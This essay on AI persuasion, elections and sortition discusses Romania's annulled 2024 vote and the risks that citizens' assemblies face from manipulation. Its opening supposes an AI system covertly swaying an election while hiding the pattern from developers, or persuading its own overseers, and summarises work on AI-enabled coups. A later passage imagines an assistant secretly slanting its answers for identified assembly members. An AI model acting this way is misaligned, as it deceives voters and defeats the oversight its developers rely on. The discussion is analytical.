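An AI system with a lasting preference between the candidates could interfere in the same way without anyone at the company having decided to. It would have to act on that preference consistently across millions of separate conversations while hiding the pattern from its developers. There is no public evidence that any system has tried to decide an election for its own ends.

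A slant that arises by accident in training is more likely, and it could push many voters the same way. But it would not amount to control, because nobody, including the system, would have chosen the direction. An AI system that sought power might find it easier to persuade its few overseers than a whole electorate. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems could persuade the people who audit them.

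Research on longer-run dangers puts less weight on elections. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could replace many of them. They list persuasion, cyberattack and strategic planning among the capabilities that would help. They also warn of secret loyalties, in which someone trains widely used systems to secretly serve one person. A small group with such systems might win an election by persuasion, then use its other advantages to prevent any correction.

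Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI does more of the work, that need shrinks, and so does the reason to serve people, even if nobody plots to seize power. Citizens would still have the vote, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would be enough without the other forms of influence. Cheap AI persuasion would make this worse, since it could weaken the vote, the main form of control citizens had left.

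Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and they distinguish what a system can do from the power people choose to give it. They also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They objected that most experiments ask participants to make little or no sacrifice.

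That objection still applies to most of the newer experiments, including the one in which AI raised donations from a £1 bonus. It is less reassuring about elections, because an individual voter also has little at stake. One vote hardly ever changes the result, so a voter who chooses the wrong candidate is usually no worse off than one who chooses well. Schumpeter thought people were careless about politics for much the same reason.

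### Romania's annulled election

In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election largely because of how an online campaign had influenced voters. Călin Georgescu, an independent who had averaged about 5% in the polls according to the Polish research centre OSW (2024), had won the first round on 24 November with 22.94%. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence notes about the campaign. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the court took up the matter on its own initiative and unanimously cancelled the whole election. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) describes this sequence of events.

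The Romanian court held that Georgescu's preferential treatment on social media had distorted voters' expression of their will, according to *Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025). It reasoned that voters have a right to accurate information and to protection from unjustified influence. It also objected that his promoters had omitted the labels required on electoral advertising, and that he had declared zero campaign spending, a claim the intelligence notes contradicted. The court did not find that officials had miscounted the votes, so it came close to the view that a correctly counted vote can lack authority because of how the voter's opinion was formed.

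The ruling contained no estimate of how many votes the online campaign had moved. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, roughly a sixth of his total. To put him in the runoff, the campaign would have had to win him about that many votes, or somewhat fewer if it took them from the two candidates just behind him. But fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so almost any irregularity could have changed who faced him.

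Two years later, it is still unclear who was behind the promotion. Prosecutors are investigating how money the National Liberal Party meant for its own candidate paid for publicity for Georgescu, as Neag (2026) reports in *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate*. In November 2026, Romania's current president, Nicușor Dan, said that Russian interference had not been the legal ground for the annulment. Elbers (2026) reports in *2024* that Dan added within hours that Moscow had nevertheless tried to manipulate the election. Dan has also suggested that his office may not publish a separate report on the annulment.

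Elena Lasconi, who would have faced Georgescu in the runoff and stood to gain from the ruling, called it "trampling on democracy". Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the court, told Novacovici (2026), in *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*, that it was a stain on the court's history. The court's current president, Simina Tănăsescu, said the ruling had alerted the world to the risks of digital technology and AI, as Ilie (2026) reports in *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*.

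Georgescu appealed to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing in part that he had been given no chance to refute the accusations. The court rejected his application without examining the evidence, because the right to free elections he relied on applies only to electing a legislature, and the president is not part of Romania's legislature.

### How much proof should void a vote

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, used the Romanian case to set general standards but did not judge its facts. Its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) holds that a court may annul an election only in exceptional circumstances, when irregularities raise genuine and objective doubts about the result. The report considers it too strict to require proof that the irregularities changed the result. Some countries require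 only a possibility that they did, while others, apparently including Romania, require a probability.

Under the Commission's standards, a court that acts on its own initiative must explain its evidence and why it finds that evidence convincing, and it must not rely solely on classified intelligence. The Commission found it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify an annulment, and noted that success on social media does not in itself break any rule. Courts should look instead at violations of campaign finance and transparency rules, and can also take foreign interference into account.

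The outcome of a case like Alder's could easily depend on whether the court asks if persuasion probably changed the result or only if it possibly did. Alder won by 10,000 votes, so the AI systems changed the result if more than 5,000 people switched because of them. Suppose the best study estimates that 8,000 did, with a standard error of 6,000. If the errors follow a bell curve and the court has no other evidence, there is about a 69% chance that the true number is above 5,000. A court that asks whether persuasion probably changed the result would annul the election. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4,000 to 20,000, so a scientist would say that the systems might have had no effect. If a possibility were enough, a court could annul almost any close election.

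Even that study would need a comparison group of similar voters whom the systems had not contacted, and courts will rarely have one. This makes the Commission's focus on broken rules attractive, since investigators can trace undeclared money and unlabelled advertisements. But if Alder's campaign declared all its spending and disclosed its use of AI, it would break no rule, however effectively it exploited voters' fears.

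A looser standard would invite abuse. A government that expected to lose could ask friendly judges to find manipulation, and might stay in office in the meantime, as Iohannis did. A candidate's opponent could secretly pay for fake accounts that supported the candidate, then expose them after the candidate won. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that swarms could spread doubts about courts and electoral commissions until people accepted a postponed election or a rejected result. A persuader could then use the remedy for manipulation to overturn an honest vote.

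Norway has a stricter safeguard. Two thirds of its parliament can order a new election if something extraordinary has prevented a significant part of the electorate from voting. This rule is difficult to abuse, but it would not help Birch, because all 15,000 voters who switched were able to vote.

### A power that nobody uses

Suppose one company supplied nearly every voter's AI assistant and could reliably choose the winner of any election, but never did. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to think that citizens would still have lost something. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in their choices at will, even without using it. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still not free, because the master could stop him at any time. *On the People's Terms* (2012) extends this idea to government, arguing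 that a state dominates its citizens unless they share equally in controlling it. In this example, citizens would have that control only as long as the company allowed it.

The power would probably affect elections even if the company never used it. Candidates who knew about it would hesitate to propose breaking up the company or taxing it more heavily. The company's interests would then shape the options voters had, even though testers would find no biased answers.

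One reply is that every mass medium has had some power of this kind. Globo could edit a debate, and British politicians courted the owner of *The Sun* for years after the paper claimed to have won the 1992 election for the Conservatives. If such power destroys self-government, no modern democracy has ever governed itself. Pettit's supporters can answer that media owners did dominate citizens to some extent, and that this is a good reason to limit media ownership. The harm depends on how far others can check the power, for example through rival outlets, independent regulators and laws that citizens can change.

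Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that unused power reduces people's freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. Thomas Simpson points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that a large enough group of citizens could always join together to interfere with anyone, so if the mere ability to interfere made people unfree, nobody could be free.

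No company today could reliably choose the winner of an election, so this strong form of domination is still hypothetical. A company that could shift the margin by a point or two could decide only close elections. But candidates don't know in advance which elections will be close, so they might have reason to stay on good terms with the company in every race.

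## Choosing citizens by lot: institutions less exposed to mass persuasion

Swaying a close election would matter much less if elections decided fewer things. Advocates of sortition would give some or all lawmaking to citizens chosen by lot. These citizens would not have to win over the public to take their seats, so there would be no election campaign for AI to run. But someone would still have to inform them before they made decisions.

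### The reformers' case

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has worked out how sortition could replace elections altogether, first in *Against Elections* (2014) and then in his book *Lottocracy* (2024). Like the democratic realists, he starts from how little most voters know. Many can't say what their representative has done, or whether it was good for them. *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (Guerrero 2021) argues that such voters can't hold officials to account, which leaves officials free to serve the rich and powerful, a problem he calls capture. Persuasive AI would strengthen his argument, because voters who can't judge a policy themselves depend on whoever explains it to them.

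In Guerrero's book, 20 legislatures of 450 people each replace the US Congress. Each handles one subject, such as health care, and replaces a third of its members every year. Greene (2026) reports in *Lottocracy*, a review of the book, that Guerrero puts a citizen's lifetime odds of serving in some such body at roughly 12%. The national legislatures would need only 3,000 new members a year, so to reach 12%, nearly all the places would have to be in state and local bodies. In the 2021 version of Guerrero's proposal, members earn about $500,000 a year, provided they have no prohibited contact with interested parties.

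The political theorist Hélène Landemore puts more weight on what groups know collectively. *Open Democracy* (2020) proposes randomly chosen assemblies that stay open to ideas from everyone else, and *Politics Without Politicians* (2026) argues that citizens could do without politicians. Elections favour loud and confident people, while a lottery also brings in the shy. A famous example of collective knowledge is the crowd at a country fair whose guesses at the weight of an ox had a median very close to the truth. But the people in that crowd wrote their guesses on separate cards, whereas assembly members spend days talking to one another, so their mistakes are less likely to cancel out.

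The political scientist James Fishkin has a more modest aim. In his deliberative polls, organizers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to learn about an issue and discuss it, then survey them again. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues present this method as a way to clarify the will of the people amid misinformation and propaganda. On this account, the popular will is what citizens would think if they had time and good information.

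### Drawing 150 people

Suppose Alder and Birch's country lets a minipublic decide whether to close some rural hospitals. A *minipublic* is a small body of randomly chosen citizens who hear evidence, discuss it and then make a recommendation or a decision. The organisers send out invitations at random and draw 150 members from the people who accept. One member is Rosa, the voter who received the misleading message about Birch's record on hospitals.

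Bagg points out in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that an honest draw stops anyone from influencing who gets a seat. Persuaders also don't know whom to target until the draw is over.

Chance alone can make the members unrepresentative. In a simple random sample of *n* people, if a share *p* of the population holds an opinion, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 150 people and an evenly divided public, the margin is 8 percentage points, so the share of members who want to keep the hospitals will usually be between 42% and 58%. If 55% of the public want to keep them, about one such body in eight will start without a majority for keeping them. A group that makes up 1% of the population will have no members in 22% of draws. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 people, which is far too many for a single discussion.

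Organisers therefore usually stratify the draw, setting quotas so that members match the population in traits such as age, sex and region. Many panels can satisfy the same quotas. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains that selection software assigns a probability to each of these panels and draws one. The quotas remove chance errors in the chosen traits, but someone has to choose those traits. Quotas for age and region but not for past votes could still produce a panel full of Birch supporters. The public will also find software harder to check than numbered balls in a drum.

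People who decline the invitation can distort the result more than chance does. Suppose half the population distrusts the government, and 3% of that half accept, compared with 6% of the other half. Only 50 of the 150 members will then be distrustful instead of 75, an error of 17 points that quotas for age and sex might not correct. A campaign could increase the error by urging its supporters to accept if invited.

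Members also drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) points out that earlier research on selection dealt only with the original panel. Replacements can be a weak point, as in 2018, when Ireland's Citizens' Assembly removed seven of them after learning that a recruiter had found them through acquaintances.

### Evidence, discussion and decision

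Rosa and the others then spend several weekends hearing evidence. This protects her well against a selective campaign, because somebody will probably mention that the bills Birch opposed would have closed the emergency ward. In Fishkin's polls, a committee with members from different sides checks the briefing materials for balance. Participants question experts who disagree, and can send other questions to neutral fact-checkers. Guerrero would also make experts disclose who funds and employs them.

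However, whoever sets the agenda has a lot of influence. If members are briefed only on which hospitals to close, they may never discuss a tax that would keep all the hospitals open. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who reviewed Guerrero's book for Boston Review, expects special interests to have the most time and money to put proposals to the new legislatures. An industry that feared regulation could flood them with distractions.

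Expert witnesses are another target. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) describes the philosopher Lachlan Umbers's objection that wealthy interests would pay for favourable research instead of approaching members. Guerrero suggests picking experts at random from a database, which would make it hard to plant a particular witness but would not help if an industry had spent years funding most of the field.

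Between the expert sessions, members talk in small groups. Trained facilitators make sure that quiet people get to speak and that both sides' arguments come up. In a poll Fishkin and colleagues held in the United States in 2019, over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This is only partly reassuring, because participants in the AI experiments were very poor at noticing when someone misled them.

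Influence can also come from other members. *Policy by the People*, Porter's review of Landemore's 2026 book, discusses her account of a surgeon she calls Omar, who shouted at experts during a French assembly on climate change. Landemore was puzzled that the other members liked and respected him. Porter thinks Omar was becoming a political leader, and expects some people to do so in any such group. A lobbyist who won over one member like Omar might not need to approach many others.

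AI could take over some of the facilitators' work. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had a Google DeepMind system draft group statements from people's written opinions. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) suggests using AI to let the wider public help set an assembly's agenda. In both uses, the system's output would affect what gets left out. If it sorted 40,000 public comments into ten themes, an idea that fitted none of them might never reach the assembly's members.

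*Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for people who can't attend. This lets many more people take part, but if every agent ran on the same company's model, they could all share its slant, like the followers of a single persuader. At least for summaries, organisers could use systems from two companies and have members correct both versions.

Organisers have the least control over what members do at home. Courts tell jurors not to research a case themselves, but few people would obey such a rule for months, and Guerrero wants his legislators to consult the public. A member can therefore ask their usual chatbot about hospital funding, and nobody else will see its answer.

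At the end, members vote or fill in a questionnaire. Fishkin keeps individual answers confidential, which protects people from pressure to agree with the group. Confidentiality would also stop a briber from checking how a member voted. But it means the public can't ask Rosa to explain her vote.

### What one weekend changed

The best-documented deliberative poll is America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

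The share of Republicans who wanted the country to accept fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Republican support for protecting people brought to the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. Democrats' support for some of the most ambitious redistributive proposals fell by about 40 points. Opinions in the control group hardly changed.

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed both groups for more than a year. They combined answers on the 26 most polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

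| Average score of those who attended | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the change had faded after ten months, and the rest was hard to distinguish from changes in the control group. The effects of talking to AI faded similarly. Fishkin and colleagues argue that the fading doesn't matter when the purpose is to advise a government, because the advice comes from people who have just considered the question. It matters more for Guerrero's legislators, who would serve for three years and go home to their usual news sources.

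More surprisingly, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points in October 2020, while the control group favoured him by only 3.8. The weekend can't explain all of that difference, because the participants were better educated from the start and Democrats' lead over Republicans was already about 8 points larger among them. Fishkin and colleagues tried to account for such differences by predicting each participant's vote from their earlier answers. Participants with middling views still chose Biden more often than predicted. The researchers think the weekend made people more interested in politics, since participants followed the campaign more closely and knew more about Congress ten months later.

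Even a quarter of that difference would be much larger than the usual effect of campaign contact in a general election. The changes in policy opinions also show what a dishonest organiser might do. Fishkin's team took great care over balance, but a government with something to gain could run a similar weekend with slanted briefings.

### When the public votes on the recommendation

Most assemblies only advise, and the recommendations of some of the best known have gone to a referendum. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia chose 160 citizens by lot to review its voting system. After most of a year's work, they voted 146 to 7 for a new system in which voters would rank candidates. The government put the proposal to a referendum in May 2005 and set the threshold at 60%, and it failed with 57.7% of the vote.

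Ordinary campaigning could have closed that gap. In the field experiments on American ballot measures, campaign contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 points. If supporters had reached three quarters of British Columbia's voters with equally effective contact, and opponents had done nothing, the proposal would have narrowly passed. The province held another referendum on the system in 2009, this time with public money for campaigns on both sides, and support fell to 39%. The wording of the question and the political situation had also changed, so the campaigns may not have caused the fall.

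Reformers had more success in Ireland. In 2016 and 2017, 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends considering the country's constitutional ban on most abortions. In their final votes, 87% opposed keeping the ban as it stood, and 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. In the May 2018 referendum, 66.4% of voters backed removing the ban.

The assembly probably influenced politicians more than voters. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three quarters of voters said they had made up their minds long before the campaign. Persuasion was still a concern, and about two weeks before the vote, Facebook blocked referendum advertisements from abroad and Google stopped running all referendum advertisements.

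A referendum lets the public make the final decision, but it also exposes that decision to mass persuasion again. Leaving the decision to the assembly avoids this, but then most people have no vote on the outcome.

### Deferring to people nobody elected

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont argues that letting citizens chosen by lot make the decision demands blind deference from everyone else. After the Dallas weekend, for example, 34% of the Republicans who had attended wanted fewer refugees, but other Republicans had not heard the same discussion and had little reason to change their minds. The participants no longer thought like the people they had been chosen to represent. If their new opinion became law, other Republicans would have to obey it on the grounds that they would have agreed if they had been there.

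Defenders can reply that deference doesn't have to be blind. An assembly can publish its evidence and its members' stated reasons for changing their minds. A Republican could then learn why members who once shared her opinions came to disagree with her. That is more than most voters know about why their party holds a position. But if she still disagrees after reading the reasons, she needs some way to act on that disagreement. Lafont would have minipublics contribute to public debate instead of settling it.

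In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), Lafont and Nadia Urbinati extend the criticism. By choosing between parties, voters choose the direction of policy until the next election. Under Guerrero's plan, about 99.997% of citizens would have no direct influence over national policy at any given time and could not vote the legislators out.

Guerrero replies that a real chance of serving is worth more than one vote among millions. He adds that people could still protest, petition and organise, and that elections hardly hold anyone to account now. Kolodny objects that if voters' opinions come from ignorance or capture, as Guerrero thinks, legislators chosen by lot would have no reason to listen to the same people's opinions when they protest.

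Kolodny's objection is a strong argument against abolishing elections. Greene adds that lottocracy gives mass movements no organisation through which to take power. That would weaken Przeworski's reason for losers to keep the peace, since they could not work to win next time and could only hope that the next draw went their way.

Lottocracy may be more popular than these objections suggest. In a January 2020 poll cited in Boston Review's *The Case for Abolishing Elections*, 65% of respondents thought willing people chosen by lottery would do better than elected politicians. But people's belief in such a body's legitimacy doesn't show that it would have the right to rule.

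Slater argues that Guerrero's reasoning could justify rule by AI just as well. He imagines a system called Landru that knows what everyone wants and makes better policy than any legislature. If responsiveness and good results were all that mattered, people ought to let it govern. Slater objects that the people would not have authorised its decisions. He proposes that a lottery-chosen body or an AI draft policies and the community approve them, perhaps by a vote, as long as people can understand what they are approving. This procedure, much the same as the one British Columbia used in 2005, leaves the final decision exposed to a campaign.

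### Six members or ten thousand voters

Guerrero thinks randomly chosen legislators would be poor targets for the powerful, because each has a small influence over one subject for only three years. But there are very few of them. If the hospital assembly is leaning towards closure by 80 to 70, a persuader who wants to keep the hospitals open has to change only six minds, while Alder needed just over 10,000. If a vote in Alder's election cost $50 to $75, as researchers estimated for chatbots, the same budget would allow about $100,000 for each of the six members.

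A persuader would have to reach the assembly's members. If the rules ban outside contact, every approach risks being reported. If the persuader approached 30 members, and each had a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody did would be only about 4%. Texting a million voters usually breaks no rule, so a campaign has no need to hide it. Organisers can also keep members' names secret until the assembly is over, and an assembly that meets for only a few weekends leaves a persuader little time.

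These defences fail if members bring their questions to the persuader. A company with a popular assistant might be talking to 100 of the 150 members. It could recognise them from their questions, such as how to question Saturday's witness on emergency care, and slant its answers only for them. Outside testers would almost certainly miss this. Organisers could offer members an assistant whose conversations both sides can inspect. That would be closer to a trial, in which each side hears what the other tells the jury, but members could still use their own phones at home.

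Bagg doubts that any lottery-chosen legislature could protect itself from manipulation. Laws affect one another, so members would need years of training to judge them for themselves, and whoever trained them could manipulate them. With shorter terms, they would depend even more on facilitators. An assembly that answers one question in a few weekends, with opposing advocates in the room, is probably harder to manipulate than an electorate, but a legislature whose members are publicly known and serve for three years may well be easier to manipulate than one.

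### Arrangements that keep elections

Bagg would give randomly chosen citizens a narrower job. His "citizen oversight juries" would decide whether officials had favoured a private interest over the public. For example, if a regulator approved a merger of two hospital companies, opponents could accuse it of favouring the companies. A jury would hear both sides and answer yes or no within days or weeks. The two sides would supply most of the information, so jurors would depend less on staff who appear neutral. As in a criminal trial, the argument between the two sides is meant to reveal the truth, although the jurors would not be perfect reasoners.

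The table compares this with other ways to combine lotteries and elections.

| Arrangement | What people chosen by lot do | Where mass persuasion could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot-measure review (Oregon) | Study a measure and write a statement for voters | The vote on the measure |
| Permanent citizens' council (East Belgium) | Set topics for public deliberation | Elections to the parliament that receives the advice |
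| Second chamber chosen by lot | Approve or reject bills from an elected chamber | Elections to the first chamber |
| Oversight jury | Judge specific accusations against officials | Elections of the politicians who make the laws |
| Lottery for the right to vote | Elect the government | Opinions formed before the draw |

Oregon's reviews are the most direct attempt to help voters resist a campaign. A panel of about two dozen citizens questions advocates and experts, then writes a statement about a ballot measure. The state has printed these statements in its voters' pamphlet, but voters can ignore them. In 2010 a panel opposed longer minimum sentences for some repeat offenders by 21 to 3, but the measure passed with 57% of the vote. Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin have proposed a more ambitious remedy, in which the whole country would hold organised discussions shortly before a national election.

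López-Guerra (2021) defends allocating the right to vote by lottery. Only a random sample of citizens would vote, after learning about the candidates. He claims only that no other voting system is better than this one where the case for it is strongest. Campaigns could no longer target known voters months in advance, and the voters would have time to check what they heard.

The sample would have to be large. Without AI, Birch had the support of 51% of voters, but a random sample of about 1,000 voters would elect Alder roughly a quarter of the time by chance. Neither campaign could arrange that error in its favour, but the losing side might find it hard to accept. With 10,000 voters, the chance of electing Alder would fall to about 2%, though organisers would have to inform ten times as many people and keep persuaders away from them.
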